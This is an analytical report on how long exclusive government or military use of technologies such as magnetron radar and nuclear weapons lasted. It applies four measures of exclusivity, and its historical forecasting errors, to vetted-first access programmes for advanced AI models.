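# How long exclusive government or military use of strategic technologies has lasted, and what that suggests for vetted-first access to AI

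## What counts as exclusive use, and how to measure its length

Governments and their armed forces have often been the first users of a powerful technology, and for a time the only ones. Radar, nuclear weapons, strong encryption, precise satellite navigation, detailed satellite images and secret ways into other people's computers all went through a period of exclusive access, in which only an authorised group could use the capability. Since April 2026, AI developers have deliberately created such periods by giving new models to approved organisations before everyone else. The practical question for them, and for any government that backs the arrangement, is how long the gap will last.

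The length of exclusive access determines what the approved users can sensibly attempt. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement that opened the AI model Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders of widely used software, estimated that defending the world's computer systems "might take years" and expected AI capabilities to advance substantially within months. If both estimates are right, the defenders will not finish in time and will have to choose what to fix first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicts similarly difficult releases in other fields where the same capability helps both attackers and defenders.

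The general opinion tends to be that exclusive use doesn't last long, but that is too vague for planning. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) holds that national monopolies on technology are increasingly hard to maintain, and that even purely American inventions are unlikely to stay in American hands for long. RAND, the American research institute, describes two views of what an early lead in artificial general intelligence would be worth. In one, rivals invest and imitate, and the lead erodes at an uncertain speed; in the other, the leader might entrench itself permanently.

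In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, Brow (2017), an American air force officer, used the history of early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft to study how long a technological advantage lasts. He reached the "wholly unsatisfying answer: it depends". It depends above all on the adversary, since an advantage over a terrorist group or a poor state lasts longer than one over a state with comparable laboratories and factories. This answer is more useful than Brow suggests, because it implies that a single figure for how long a technology stayed exclusive usually combines several different durations.

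### Vetted-first access

Vetted-first access means giving a new AI capability to approved organisations before, or instead of, the general public. It restricts who can use the capability but leaves the capability itself largely intact. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's programme as shifting effort from limiting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The approved group can be small or large. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's small cohort with OpenAI's preference for wider distribution under graduated safeguards.

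Such a programme only works with a closed-weight model. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private, so people can use the model only through the developer's own service or an approved host. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model, and that publishing the weights permanently removes these options because copies circulate and run on private machines. Exclusivity therefore ends once an open-weight model as good as the restricted one is published, and no later decision can restore it.

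OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* announced early access for defenders and predicted that many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the period before such capabilities spread an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She thinks modest efforts to lengthen it are worthwhile, but that it is a mistake to treat it as permanent.

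### Four measures of the same history

Rival lag is the time from the leader's first working use of a technology until a competing state or developer has an equivalent. Public lag is the time from that same first use until an ordinary buyer, researcher or downloader can get an equivalent. The restriction period is how long a formal rule limiting access stayed in force, such as a secrecy order, an export licence or a developer's list of approved customers. The effective end is the date when a workaround, copy or substitute removed most of the advantage, even if the rule was still in force.

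*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect rival lag and public lag to differ for AI. It models what happens as developers learn to train AI systems with less computing power. A given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more actors can reach it, but any given budget also buys more performance. In the paper's illustration, a very large investor reaches a capability first, an actor with a moderate budget reaches it later, and smaller actors reach it later still. By then, the earlier actors have developed better capabilities.

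A hypothetical technology shows how much the four measures can differ. Suppose that in 1988 a physicist publishes the principle of a scanner that maps tunnels from the air. An army unit flies the first working scanner in March 1994. The government bans sales to anyone outside the armed forces in January 1996, and a minister announces that the scanner exists in September 1997. In March 1999 a rival state flies its own scanner, which maps as deeply and sharply as the first. In June 2003 commercial survey companies discover that software can combine readings from ordinary, legal instruments into maps nearly as good. A foreign manufacturer starts selling a full equivalent to any buyer in March 2006, and the government repeals the ban in January 2011.

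| Measure | Counted from | Counted to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lag | March 1994 | March 1999 | 5 years |
| Effective end | March 1994 | June 2003 | June 2003, or 9 years 3 months after first use |
| Public lag | March 1994 | March 2006 | 12 years |
| Restriction period | January 1996 | January 2011 | 15 years |

The scanner was exclusive for either five years or fifteen, depending on how exclusive use is defined. The rival state succeeded in 1999, but the survey companies had to wait another four years. Secrecy alone kept the scanner exclusive for almost two years after the first flight, until the ban began. The ban then remained in effect for more than seven years after it had stopped protecting much.

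The order would change with other dates. A government may lift a restriction long before anyone else can build the technology, and a version may go on sale to the public before a rival military has one. The only fixed relation is that the advantage over the general public cannot outlast the public lag, because anyone can have an equivalent once that lag ends.

For an AI developer, the restriction period is the easiest of the four to control and probably the least informative. A developer can limit its model to approved customers for years while an equally good model is available for anyone to download. A developer worried about ordinary criminals needs to estimate the public lag and the effective end. If it is worried about a hostile state with its own AI laboratories, it needs to estimate the rival lag, which may be much shorter.

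### Rules for dating a case

Exclusive use is best measured from first working use, when the technology itself first did its job, in the field or in a full test. The idea is usually much older, and an announcement can come at almost any point. For the scanner, counting from the physicist's article would lengthen the rival lag from five years to more than ten, and counting from the minister's announcement would shorten it to eighteen months. *Will the US government control the first AGI* warns of this problem in the data it uses, a set of important technologies from 1880 to 2023 that does not consistently take the same stage of development as "the invention".

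Brow adds a separate date, the "demonstration point", when use of a technology shows everyone that it is feasible. Rivals then have to decide whether to copy it, counter it or live with it. Exclusive use can begin well before that point. Several of Anthropic's partners had already used Claude Mythos Preview for weeks when the company announced it in April 2026, so counting from the announcement would leave those weeks out.

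A technology available to others should count as a match only if it performs comparably. Crude versions of most technologies appear early, so counting them would make nearly every monopoly look brief. Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. The frontier is the most capable set of AI models at a given date, and it moves. A fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, stays the same while the cost of reaching it falls. Exclusive access concerns a fixed capability, so the leader can stay ahead of every competitor indefinitely and still lose exclusive use of capabilities it reached earlier.

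Any claim that two models are "comparable" needs to name the test used, because the choice of test can change the measured gap by months. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. On short tasks that each require a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations.

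Other measurements spread in the same way:

- *How far behind are open models* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The gap was roughly 8 to 10 months where the test data were private and 4 to 6 months where they were public. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may well be the more honest one.
- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap in early 2026 at four months on an index that merges many abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later result, from October, of 6 to 7 months for cyber skills alone.

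AISI's figures also run from release date to release date, so they leave out any time its developer spent using the leading model internally before release. The public lag as defined above is longer by that amount.

If a case of exclusive use is still running, its length so far should be recorded as a minimum. Statisticians call such a case censored. Suppose three monopolies ended after 4, 6 and 10 years and a fourth has run for 40 years so far. Dropping the fourth gives an average of under 7 years. Treating it as though it ended today gives 15, which is still too low because the fourth will last longer than 40 years. The median is safer because it stays at 8 years, halfway between 6 and 10, however long the fourth lasts.

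We can learn much less from a censored case that began recently. If an access programme is still running after eight months, we can infer little more than that it will last at least eight months in total. Any list of cases also omits capabilities that governments still keep wholly secret, and no dating rule can correct for that. The missing cases are presumably among the longest.

Dating cases consistently makes it possible to calculate a base rate, which is how often, or for how long, something happened in comparable past cases. *Will the US government control the first AGI* gives a simple example, though for control rather than duration. Of 27.5 important technologies, 7.7 arose under sole or joint control of the US government, a base rate of 28 percent (the fractions come from technologies with several developers). The rate was 35 percent during the world wars and the Cold War and 19 percent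 in other years. The paper warns that the samples are small and that the list omits obvious candidates, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A base rate for duration that rests on radar, nuclear weapons and a few others has even fewer cases, and people tend to remember those cases because they were dramatic. It can suggest an order of magnitude and show which circumstances went with short or long monopolies, but it can't support a forecast to the month.

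### How exclusivity ends

Six kinds of event can bring exclusive access to a close.

- In an independent rediscovery, an outsider finds the same thing without a leak or theft.
- In a theft or leak, a spy or intruder takes the secret, or an insider gives it away.
- In a capture, an opponent gets hold of a working example, usually in war, and learns from it.
- With a workaround, outsiders get much the same result, or cancel the holder's benefit, by a route that the restriction does not cover.
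- With a commercial substitute, a company sells something good enough that buyers no longer need the restricted version.
- In a deliberate release, the holder decides to let others have the capability.

More than one of these can operate at once. Spies may save a rival several years on a weapon that its own scientists would eventually have built, so the rival lag reflects both the theft and the rival's own ability. Brow ranks secrecy low among the things that make an advantage last. He argues that it adds only a little time against a state capable of competing, because once a technology has been demonstrated, the other side will look for an equivalent or a cheap way to protect itself.

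Several of these endings have counterparts in AI. Ee and Kraprayoon expect open-weight models to keep improving, and think a state such as China could develop its own frontier cyber capabilities or steal them through adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Toner raises a possibility closer to a workaround, that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. The restricted model would then lose most of its advantage even if nobody had trained another model as good.

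How exclusive use ends also determines who gains access. If a foreign intelligence service steals the technology, a rival state may have it years before the public does, whereas an open-weight release makes a model available to rival states, criminals and hospital security teams on the same day.

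## Radar and the cavity magnetron, 1935 to 1946

A radar set transmits short pulses of radio waves and picks up the echoes. The delay before an echo returns gives a target's distance, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. The beam gets narrower as the antenna gets larger relative to the wavelength, so an antenna small enough for an aircraft can form a narrow beam at 10 centimetres but not at 1.5 metres, the wavelength of the first British airborne sets. Their broad beam also struck the ground, and the ground's echo drowned out any target farther away than the aircraft's height. *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron* (Redhead, 2001) lists sharper images and equipment compact enough for aircraft and ships as two other gains from moving to 10 centimetres. The transmitters of 1939 were too weak at 10 centimetres, because their output power fell rapidly at wavelengths below about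 1.5 metres.

### Radar itself was never exclusive

Several countries developed radar in the 1930s, mostly in secret. *The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013) describes German naval trials in 1933, an American army device that detected ships entering New York Bay in 1934, and a French obstacle detector that the liner *Normandie* carried from 1935. In February 1935, the British physicist Robert Watson-Watt wrote a memorandum on detecting aircraft by radio. Two weeks later, a test near Daventry showed that a bomber reflected enough of a BBC transmitter's signal to be detected.

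Britain and Germany both entered the war in 1939 with working radar. Britain had a chain of coastal stations that could detect high-flying aircraft about 150 miles away. Germany had Freya for early warning and was introducing Würzburg, which used a wavelength of about half a metre and located aircraft precisely enough to aim guns at them. Secrecy hid each side's progress from the other but did little to prevent either from developing radar. The rival lag for radar itself is therefore close to zero, and which country led is debatable.

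### The cavity magnetron

Britain's real lead was in the cavity magnetron, a device that generates powerful radio waves at very short wavelengths. It is a copper block with a large central hole and a ring of smaller holes, or cavities, that each open into the centre through a slot. A heated rod in the middle gives off electrons. A high voltage pulls them towards the copper while a magnet bends their paths, so they sweep around past the slots. This sets currents oscillating in the cavities, much as air blown across an opening makes a whistle sound. The oscillation bunches the electrons, which strengthens the oscillation, and a loop of wire in one cavity draws off the energy. The size of the cavities determines the wavelength. Solid copper carries heat away well, so the device can run at high power.

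John Randall and Henry Boot, two physicists at the University of Birmingham, worked out their design for the cavity magnetron in one afternoon in November 1939. On 21 February 1940 their first model produced 400 watts at just under 10 centimetres. It was a laboratory device with sealing-wax joints and a vacuum pump that had to run continuously. Eric Megaw's team at the General Electric Company (GEC), a British manufacturer, turned it into a sealed, portable tube that worked in short, intense pulses. In May 1940, just before the German breakthrough, Maurice Ponte brought a French magnetron to Britain. Its cathode (the heated rod) had an oxide coating, which the British tube turned out to need. By mid-August a prototype radar with a magnetron had detected an aircraft, and by September GEC's tubes were reaching 100 kilowatts.

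The British government then shared the magnetron with the United States. France had fallen and British factories could not meet the demand, so in August 1940 Churchill approved a mission under the scientist Henry Tizard to exchange military secrets for American help. In September the mission brought GEC's tube number 12 to Washington, where, Blanchard and colleagues write, it astonished the American experts. American industry later built it into more than 150 types of radar. Britain had held the magnetron alone for about seven months, and sharing it added an ally to the authorised group without giving the enemy access. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the resulting Allied lead over German radar at two or three years.

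Others built cavity magnetrons before Randall and Boot, though the two almost certainly did not know it. Mike Diprose reviewed the original papers in the Defence Electronics History Society's *Transmission Lines* (2017) and found several predecessors.

| Country | Date | Device | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1935 and 1938 | Patent applications for four-cavity designs | No high-power radar before 1943 |
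| Soviet Union | 1936–37 | 300 watts at 9 cm | Published in Russian in 1940 |
| Japan | 1939 | 500 watts at 10 cm | Developed into a naval radar |
| Switzerland | 1939 | 15 watts at 15 cm, one cavity | Civilian radio links after the war |
| Britain | February 1940 | 400 watts at just under 10 cm | Airborne and naval radar from 1941 |

The Japanese magnetron is the strongest evidence against a British lead. Shigeru Nakajima, one of its designers, saw the Birmingham magnetron in a London museum in 1953 and at first could not tell it from his own. But the Japanese team had run its tube continuously and seems not to have considered pulses until a delegation to Germany heard about British pulsed radar in May 1941. When pulsed, the Japanese magnetron produced 6 kilowatts, a small fraction of what GEC had reached the previous September. A lighter all-metal version followed in 1941, but Japan lacked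 the magnet material and the factories to make many. The Japanese work was a respectable start for radar on ships, but it was no match for Allied airborne radar.

How much Germany knew is disputed. Redhead writes that there was no German work on cavity magnetrons before the war, which is hard to reconcile with the patents. In *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron*, Bernard Lovell, who had led the team that put the magnetron into British bombers, recalled his astonishment at reading a 1943 German report that called the captured British tube a copy of a Russian patent. Britain's secret was the engineering that made the tube light, durable and powerful, and the evidence that developing it was worthwhile.

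### Three days over enemy territory

British night fighters carried magnetron radar from 1941 with little risk of its capture, because they flew over Britain. H2S, the bomber radar that Lovell's team began developing at the start of 1942, drew a rough map of the ground beneath an aircraft so that crews could find a city through cloud or darkness. But it was useful only over enemy territory, where some of the bombers carrying it would certainly crash.

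The magnetron was also very hard to destroy. *Historical Notes on H2S* (Lovell, 1945) describes an early ruling that H2S must use a klystron instead of a magnetron, because the klystron was more fragile and the Germans probably already knew its principles. Engineers raised the klystron's output to between 5 and 10 kilowatts within months, but it still could not meet the air force's minimum requirements. On 15 July 1942 the air minister stopped the klystron work and left open whether aircraft could carry magnetrons over Germany. The team tried to destroy the magnetron with explosives. In the most successful trial, the charge blew a ten-foot hole in the side of an aircraft, but an expert still worked out the magnetron's dimensions from the fragments.

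American scientists objected too. In *The situation with the Americans and the cavity magnetron*, Lovell recalled that a delegation in 1942 accused the British of risking the war by using the magnetron over Germany. By his account, permission came with the German defeat at Stalingrad. On the night of 30 January 1943, thirteen aircraft with H2S radar set out for Hamburg, and six reached the city with their sets working.

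On the night of 2 February, a German night fighter shot down an H2S bomber near Rotterdam. German technicians recovered nearly everything except the display. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) traces the German response through the minutes of the committee Germany set up to exploit the find. The committee first met on 22 February and decided to build six copies of the whole radar. By 19 May, fifteen weeks after the crash, Telefunken, the electronics company leading the work, had delivered four copies of the magnetron.

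Production was much harder. In June the Germans were making about six magnetrons a week, and in July one factory made ten. Bombing then destroyed that factory, and in September the committee hoped for up to five a month. British companies had made 2,000 by the end of 1941. The first reconstructed radar, built largely from British parts, flew in the summer of 1943 with a reported range of 6 kilometres, though the committee had expected at least 20. Bauer blames bombing and a shortage of engineers for the slow progress, and rejects the idea that the Germans didn't understand what they had found. Berlin, a German night-fighter radar based on the magnetron, appeared only in early 1945, and about 25 sets were installed in aircraft.

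A countermeasure, the Naxos receiver, came sooner. It detected the transmissions of British centimetre radar and entered service around September 1943, seven months after the crash. It needed no magnetron, only an antenna, an amplifier and a sensitive crystal detector, though the detectors were fragile and scarce. The British learned of Naxos in the spring of 1944 and argued for months about whether to switch H2S off. A study by Bomber Command's radar liaison officer found that losses had fallen from 4 to 2 percent of sorties during the Naxos period. Because other things had also changed, including a new display that warned crews of approaching fighters, the study doesn't prove that Naxos was harmless, but it makes it unlikely that Naxos had cancelled the advantage of H2S.

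### What the caution cost

Using an exclusive capability exposes it, but it is worth little unused. The case for holding it back depends on how soon the opponent will get an example, how long copying will take, and which side the copy will hurt more. In 1942 the H2S designers argued that Germany would need two years to turn a captured magnetron into a working radar, and they were right almost to the month. Those who wanted to hold the magnetron back were also right that Germany would soon capture one.

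Lovell calculated in *My paper on the story of the magnetron* that secrecy had delayed the equipment by six months and that the delay led to the loss of nearly a million tons of merchant shipping. The delay affected shipping because Coastal Command, which hunted submarines from the air, used a radar built from the same components. German submarine crews could detect its older 1.5-metre sets but were slow to realise that the new ones used a different wavelength. Lovell thought the delay mattered much less to the bombers, which had other navigation aids.

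The million tons is probably an upper estimate. The klystron detour did last about six months, but according to Lovell's own notes from 1945, the magnetron version was in serious trouble over the same period. It performed badly at altitude, and in June 1942 the test aircraft crashed, killing several key members of the team. At the end of that year only 50 of the 200 planned sets were ready. The engineers would have had most of these problems even without the ban.

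The delay may also have helped the Allies. If Germany had captured H2S six months earlier and taken just as long to respond, its night fighters would have had the Berlin radar from about the summer of 1944, with most of a year of bombing still to come. But the Allies were also improving their radar, and British bombers were using a sharper 3-centimetre version of H2S by November 1943, more than a year before the Berlin radar appeared.

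### Window and the proximity fuze

Window was a far simpler secret. Aircraft dropped bundles of metallised paper strips, cut to about half the wavelength of the enemy's radar. Each bundle produced an echo like a bomber's, and thousands of them hid the real aircraft. British tests had shown by the spring of 1942 that it worked, but the government held it back for more than a year because the Germans could copy it as soon as they picked up a strip, and British radar was vulnerable to the same trick. Germany had tested the same idea, under the name Düppel, and withheld it for the same reason, so each side was keeping a secret that the other already knew.

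Bomber Command first used Window against Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, and lost 12 of 791 aircraft. At the 4 percent loss rate of early 1943 it would have lost about 32, so Window may have saved around 20 bombers that night. Multiplying that figure by the number of raids in the previous year would exaggerate the losses caused by the delay, because German defences adapted within months, with new fighter tactics and a radar on a wavelength that the existing strips did not affect. The best argument for the delay is that by the time German bombers dropped their own strips over England that autumn, Germany had few bombers left to protect and Britain had better radar than in 1942.

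The Allies protected the secret of the proximity fuze by limiting where they used it. The fuze was a tiny radio set in the nose of a shell. It detonated the shell near the target, so gunners no longer needed a direct hit or an exact time setting. The American cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese aircraft with it in January 1943. For most of the next two years, the Allies fired shells fitted with the fuze only where a dud would fall into the sea or on friendly ground, as in the defence of England against flying bombs in 1944. They feared that Germany would copy the fuze and use it against Allied bomber formations. Allied artillery began using it against German troops in December 1944, during the Ardennes offensive.

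Germany had fuze projects of its own but fielded none before it surrendered. The restriction therefore achieved its purpose, but it kept the fuze out of land battles for nearly two years. The Soviet Union, an ally, still got a complete fuze from the American engineer Julius Rosenberg, who passed it to Soviet intelligence in the same month as the Ardennes fighting.

### From secret to ship's equipment

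The secrecy around the magnetron ended after the war. According to *Radio frequency for particle accelerators* (2012), the United States declassified its wartime radar research because the work had industrial potential. In May 1946, Wireless World's *Radar Technique* (1946) explained cavity magnetrons to radio enthusiasts. Manufacturers began selling radar for merchant ships that year, and American officials demonstrated a radar-equipped control tower for civilian flights.

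The table counts magnetron radar from August 1940, when a prototype first detected an aircraft; Window from the successful tests of spring 1942; and the fuze from January 1943. It counts secrecy about the magnetron from an earlier date, February 1940, because that secrecy began with the Birmingham device.

| Measure | Magnetron radar | Window | Proximity fuze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lag, Germany | About 4½ years | About zero | At least 2 years 4 months (censored) |
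| Effective end | Not before May 1945 | Partial, from late 1943 | Not before May 1945 |
| Public lag | About 6 years | About 15 months, once strips lay on the ground | No ordinary public sale |
| Restriction period | 5½ to 6 years of secrecy; about 1 year for the ban over enemy territory | About 15 months | About 23 months for use against ground troops |

For the first two and a half of the 4½ years for magnetron radar, Germany had no example to copy. Once it had one, it needed about two more years of work. With more engineers and less bombing, German industry would presumably have finished that work sooner.

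## Nuclear weapons: a four-year monopoly and an eighty-year restriction

A nuclear bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms. Only a few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain the reaction fast enough to explode. One is uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. Another is plutonium, which a country has to make in a nuclear reactor and then extract from intensely radioactive fuel.

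The United States tested the first nuclear bomb, which used plutonium, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own plutonium bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 29 August 1949. The lag was 1,505 days, a little over four years. The two bombs were comparable. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Lavrenti Beria, the police chief who ran the Soviet project, insisted on an exact copy of the American design.

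The lag was shorter for the two-stage hydrogen bomb, in which a fission bomb compresses and ignites a separate charge of fusion fuel, producing an explosion hundreds of times larger. The United States tested one on 1 November 1952 and the Soviet Union on 22 November 1955, three years and three weeks later. That gap overstates the American lead, because the American device weighed about 80 tons and needed a refrigeration plant to keep its fuel liquid, whereas a bomber dropped the Soviet one. The lag was less than 21 months if counted from March 1954, when the United States first tested a two-stage device compact enough for an aircraft to carry. Historians have not identified a spy who passed on the working design, which dates from 1951. By then the Soviet Union had its own reactors, mines and experienced designers, so it could follow quickly without a spy's help.

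Other countries took much longer.

| State | First test | Time after the first American test |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 29 August 1949 | 4.1 years |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 7.2 years |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 14.6 years |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 19.3 years |
| Israel | None acknowledged; probably had a weapon by 1967 | About 22 years |
| India | 18 May 1974 | 28.8 years |
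| South Africa | None known; first device about 1979, all dismantled by 1991 | About 34 years |
| Pakistan | 28 May 1998 | 52.9 years |
| North Korea | 9 October 2006 | 61.2 years |

Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States and everyone in the table except South Africa.

Britain took three years longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, even though it had been a partner in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where they were designed. Congress cut off the exchange of nuclear information in 1946. Britain decided to build its own bomb only in January 1947 and spent far less than the Soviet Union, so willingness to pay seems to have mattered more than knowledge.

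### What forecasters expected

American officials and scientists tried hard to predict when the monopoly would end. The historian Gordin argues in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that they had an easier problem than most forecasters, because they had only one rival to consider and already understood the technology. Their estimates still ranged from two years to never.

One of the best forecasts came in June 1945, before the first test, when a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago sent the Secretary of War *The Franck Report* (1945). It estimated that other nations might need three or four years after the first demonstration to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, gave three different ranges in the autumn of 1945, the last of them 15 to 20 years.

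| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Franck Report* | June 1945 | 1948 to 1949 | Up to a year too early |
| General Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955, at a peacetime pace | 3 to 6 years too late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| General Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
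| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | At least 3 years too late |
| CIA and other agencies | July 1949 | Mid-1953; mid-1950 at the earliest | Nearly 4 years too late |

The CIA's estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became less accurate between 1946 and 1948. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) reports that in October 1946 the agency expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and that by July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date. It repeated that date on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. A CIA paper from 20 September, three weeks after the test, still gave the same date (Burr 2009, a collection of declassified documents). The agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the estimate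 was wrong by only a few months. That was true of the earliest possible date, but the date his analysts thought most likely was nearly four years too late.

Gordin attributes some of the confusion to vagueness. "Having the bomb" could mean a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, and few forecasters said which they meant. Many also kept saying "five years" year after year, so the predicted date kept getting later.

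### Why they were wrong

Groves was counting on a shortage of uranium. In a secret letter of December 1945, he reported that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the output of the countries then producing it (Groves 1945). He thought the Soviet Union could not use its own poor ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Stalin did disregard the costs, and Soviet refiners used ore that was sometimes only 1 or 2 percent uranium, while American refiners had ore that was at least half uranium. The Soviet Union also stripped the mines of Saxony and Czechoslovakia. The *Franck Report* had warned against relying on the ore monopoly because a country covering a fifth of the world's land was likely to have uranium somewhere.

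The CIA had evidence that the Soviet uranium shortage was less severe than it believed. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in refining uranium, and 30 tons a month was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts decided that the known Soviet reserves could not support so large a programme. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which the shipping records should have led them to doubt.

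The July 1949 estimate contains a similar mistake. In a cover note, the State Department said the Soviet Union was certainly producing heavy water, which one type of plutonium reactor needs, but could not have enough for a bomb before mid-1951. The department conceded that a reactor using very pure graphite instead was possible, but added that there were "not even low grade rumors" of Soviet graphite. The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor that had already been running for a year.

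Access to secrets misled people about how soon the Soviet Union would build a bomb. Gordin observes that those with the most access to classified information tended to give the longest estimates. They knew how much industrial effort the bomb had taken and, in Groves's case, how little uranium was left for anyone else. But the destruction of Hiroshima had already revealed the most useful fact, that a bomb would work, and the American government published a long official account of the project within a week. A RAND study reported by Time used Soviet journals already in the Library of Congress to show that Soviet physicists had begun nuclear work at about the same time as the Americans.

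According to Gordin, Groves was right that uranium and heavy industry would be the Soviet project's worst obstacles, and the physics was comparatively easy. But Groves had not allowed for a government that would impose any hardship on its population to overcome them. The monopoly lasted about as long as a determined state needed to build the factories. The Soviet crash programme took four years, from August 1945 to the first test, against three and a half for the Manhattan Project, and Gordin notes that no country has ever beaten the American time.

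### How much the spies saved

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. The Carnegie Corporation (1995), drawing on David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, reports that Fuchs gave the Soviets the principle of implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium until it detonates, and a sketch of the American bomb with its main dimensions. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) compares him with three other known spies at Los Alamos and calls only his contribution decisive. David Greenglass was a machinist and Seborer an electrical technician, and each saw only a narrow part of the work. Fuchs attended meetings across the laboratory and had also helped to design the plant that enriched uranium.

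Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet project fall between one and two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range for Fuchs in 1950, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Burr, citing Holloway, gives the same range for all the spying. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) put the minimum at 18 months. The committee's staff reasoned that the American project would have been at least that much further along if the Americans had known early in the war what Soviet spies had learned by the end of 1945. This is a sensible way to estimate the time saved by avoiding dead ends, but it assumes that a lack of knowledge was holding the Soviet project back as much as it had held back the American one.

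There is reason to doubt that. Nobody could steal the plutonium itself, and Fuchs knew more about enriching uranium than about the reactors that make plutonium. Britain employed Fuchs and had legitimately learned much of what he knew, but still needed until 1952 to build a bomb. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, reject the claim that Soviet intelligence rather than Soviet physicists produced the bomb. Yuli Khariton had led the design work, so he had an interest in rejecting it, but Carr also quotes him as writing that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs. In September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design. This suggests that it would have had a working design by about then without help, though its designers had already learned a good deal from the copy.

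If the range is right, the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb between August 1950 and August 1951 without espionage, and the monopoly would have lasted five or six years. Bethe and Seitz predicted 1951 without allowing for theft, so they may have been nearly right about how long the Soviet Union would have needed on its own. The CIA's estimate of mid-1953 would still have been about two years too late. In July 1950, after a British court had convicted Fuchs, the CIA's analysts still thought that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from its spies.

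Captured material may have helped the Soviet project as much as stolen documents did. Harold Agnew, who later directed Los Alamos, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that he understood a cache of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved it about a year.

### How the United States found out

The Soviet government did not announce its test because it wanted time to build up an arsenal before the Americans reacted. Its earlier statements had also been unreliable. In November 1947, nearly two years before the test, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov declared that the bomb had long ceased to be a secret.

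The Americans detected the Soviet test by sampling the air. An atmospheric nuclear explosion scatters radioactive debris that winds can carry for thousands of miles. The US Air Force began building a detection network in 1947, and an interim version was running routinely by the spring of 1949. On 3 September, five days after the test, a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. This was the network's 112th alert. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111. More flights followed, the navy analysed rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington, and British aircraft sampled the same air mass north of Scotland. The mix of elements in the debris showed that the bomb had used plutonium and exploded in the last days of August. President Truman announced the discovery on 23 September.

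The United States therefore narrowly managed to date the end of its monopoly to within a few days. If the Soviets had tested a year earlier, before the routine flights began, the Americans might well have gone on believing they still had a monopoly.

### Whether the monopoly was decisive

Some Americans wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. In a private note of June 1946, Truman imagined dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin and then setting up "a free world". But the United States neither attacked nor issued an ultimatum.

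The United States would have had little to attack with during its monopoly. Its stockpile held 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and each took a team of about forty people roughly two days to assemble. At the start of 1948 only about thirty aircraft could carry them, all propeller-driven bombers that would have had to fly past Soviet fighters to reach their targets. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and kill as many as 2.7 million people, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. The monopoly also did not prevent Stalin from taking control of eastern Europe or blockading Berlin.

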